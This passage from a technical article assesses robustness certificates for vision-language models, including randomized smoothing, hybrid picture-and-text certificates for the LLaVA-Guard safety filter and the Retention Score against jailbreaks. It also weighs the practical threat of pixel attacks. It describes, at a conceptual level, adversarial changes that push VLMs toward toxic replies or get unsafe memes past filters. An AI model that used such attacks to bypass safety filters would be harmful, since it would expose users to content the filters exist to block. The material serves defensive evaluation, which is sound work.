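Seferis and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence. The table shows the largest radius these settings allow, which requires every copy to get the same verdict. The fourth column shows the radius spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Seferis and colleagues measured the times on four A100 GPUs.

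| Noisy copies | Lower bound *p* | Largest radius | Same change to every colour value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 | 0.5/255 | 2.8 s |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 | 0.8/255 | 38 s |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 | 1.1/255 | not reported |

This agrees with their experiments, in which 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. But a pixel attack with a budget of 8/255 can move such a picture by a distance of 12.2, over seven times the largest radius in the table. Certifying that distance with 10,000 copies would require a σ of about 3.8, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that much noise would completely hide the picture.

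The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to a single reply from the original VLM, although the paper at one point describes the radius as valid for the original model. A product would have to run the whole vote for every picture to keep the guarantee.

The judge's accuracy also matters. Seferis and colleagues prove that the bound stays valid with an imperfect judge, provided its error rate is below 50%, but their proof assumes that the judge gets harmless and harmful replies wrong equally often. Suppose 90% of the replies are harmless, and the judge recognizes all of these but also passes half of the harmful ones. It will report that 95% are harmless, and the bound will be too high. The method therefore certifies the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong.

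As Carlini and colleagues point out, a certificate covers only the inputs it was computed for. For other inputs, an evaluator has to rely on statistics, as with a benchmark.

### Certifying pictures and text together

The certificate above assumes that the text stays fixed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers an attacker who changes the picture and adds tokens to the text. The paper proves that separate certificates for the picture and the text can't simply be combined, because two changes that are each within their own limit can do more damage together.

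They tested whether an attacker could make a safety filter, LLaVA-Guard, classify unsafe memes as safe. They used 400 memes that the filter classified as unsafe only when given the picture and the text together. With σ = 0.5, they could certify 38% of the memes against a picture change of 0.5 and three added tokens. With five or more added tokens, they could certify almost none. The full calculation took about 500 seconds per meme on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the picture alone.

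The average certified picture radius was 3.76 with one added token, which is larger than anything in the table above. But this average covers only the 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate. It also depends on an extremely cautious filter, which calls a meme unsafe if more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies looks unsafe. If τ is that threshold, the radius for a change to the picture alone is

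$$r = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$$

At this threshold, the second term adds 3.9σ. With σ = 1, a meme that looks unsafe in only half of its noisy copies would get a radius of 3.9. But this threshold may also make the filter block harmless memes, since one mistaken "unsafe" verdict among thousands can be enough.

These guarantees apply to a filter with two possible outputs. According to the survey by Jain and colleagues, certification is best suited to single components, and certifying a whole VLM, with its fusion step and word-by-word answers, remains difficult.

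### The Retention Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Retention Score*, propose a cheaper certificate against jailbreaks. An image generator makes many variants of a picture, the VLM answers a set of prompts about each, and a judge gives every reply a probability of being toxic. If *a* is the probability that the reply is not toxic, the score for one reply is

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\bigl(a - (1-a),\ 0\bigr)$$

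The Retention Score is the average of *g* over all variants and prompts. According to the paper's theorem, changing the picture by a distance smaller than this score cannot make a reply toxic. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on closed models. It was 2 to 30 times faster than running attacks.

The proof in the 2024 preprint of *Retention Score* does not support its theorem. It uses a result about adding random noise directly to the picture, as in randomized smoothing, but in the proof the noise goes into the image generator instead. If the generator produced the same picture whatever the noise, the score would reflect only the model's reply to that picture. The score could then be as high as possible even if a tiny change to the picture made the reply toxic.

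Averaging over prompts causes a second problem. Suppose nine prompts get the highest possible score, 1.25, and a tenth gets 0 because its reply is on the border of being toxic. The average is 1.13, and the theorem would then imply that the tenth reply withstands any change smaller than 1.13.

Even a valid certificate would cover only very small changes to the picture here. A distance of 1.25, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, is less than 1/255 per colour value. The attack that Li, Chen and Ho used for comparison allowed changes of up to 16/255.

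The Retention Score may still be useful as a rough indicator. MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.24, and the attack succeeded on 42%, 50% and 58% of their outputs, so both measures rank the models in the same order. With three models, that would happen by chance one time in six. Within LLaVA's results, the pictures of men had the lowest score but also the lowest attack success rate, although a lower score should mean a higher success rate.

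### Estimating rare failures in ordinary use

The weighted sampling described in the first section can estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, with both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose a model reads parking signs, 1% of the photographs it receives are taken in the dark, and it misreads 2% of those and none of the others. Its true failure rate is 0.02%. A random test of 10,000 photographs would produce two failures on average, but about 14% of such tests would produce none.

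An evaluator who suspects the dark photographs can make them half of her test. She then expects about 100 failures among 5,000 of them. Each failure gets the weight *p*/*q*, where *p* is the share of dark photographs in use and *q* their share in the test:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{100 \times (0.01/0.5)}{10{,}000} = 0.02\%$$

The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. With random sampling, she would need about 500,000 photographs for the same precision.

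The method is also fragile. A daylight photograph has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, so a single daylight failure would count as much as 99 dark ones and double the estimate. If she tested no daylight photographs, she would miss such failures. And if 3% of real photographs were dark instead of 1%, the true rate would be three times her estimate. The method therefore needs good records of what users send and some testing in every condition where failures could occur.

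Some certificates also make statistical claims rather than worst-case ones. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), which deals with text, guarantees performance on altered versions of a prompt but allows up to a stated fraction of them to fail, 10% in its main results. That may be enough for accidental variation, but an attacker would search for the versions that fail.

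### Do optimized pixel changes matter in practice?

Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails when attackers can make only small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic limits too. Critics often object that no camera will ever produce the patterns that pixel attacks find, and Carlini and colleagues agree that small pixel changes are "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They also doubt that anyone has much financial reason to attack self-driving cars, but they list attackers with a clear motive, such as people who want to get banned pictures past a filter.

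Failures found by search may also point to weaknesses that matter without an attacker. OpenCLIP struggled with photographs of objects in the poses that AdvDreamer found, and a small VLM improved on independent benchmarks after training on weaknesses that a search had helped to find. The evidence is weaker for pixel attacks, because encoders trained to resist them were still misled by stickers and did worse in fog.

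Whether protection is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, a robust encoder lowered LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 6.2 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 30.5. If *s* is the share of pictures that somebody has attacked, the two effects balance when

$$6.2\,(1-s) = 30.5\,s$$

This gives *s* = 17%. If an error under attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to 0.2%.

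The objection is right about systems whose pictures come straight from the owner's equipment, such as a camera above a factory sorting line. Nobody who would gain from a mistake can control the pixels, so the real risks are blur, bad light and unusual objects.

Content filters, checks of receipts or identity documents, and agents that read web pages all accept files from strangers. An attacker controls every pixel of those files and can often try again. Attackers also have no reason to keep their pixel changes within 8/255, so a test at that limit may understate the danger.

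Someone attacking a car or robot can put up a false sign but can't choose the exact pixels that its camera records. Success rates for invisible pixel changes are therefore weak evidence of whether an attack such as a false sign would work.
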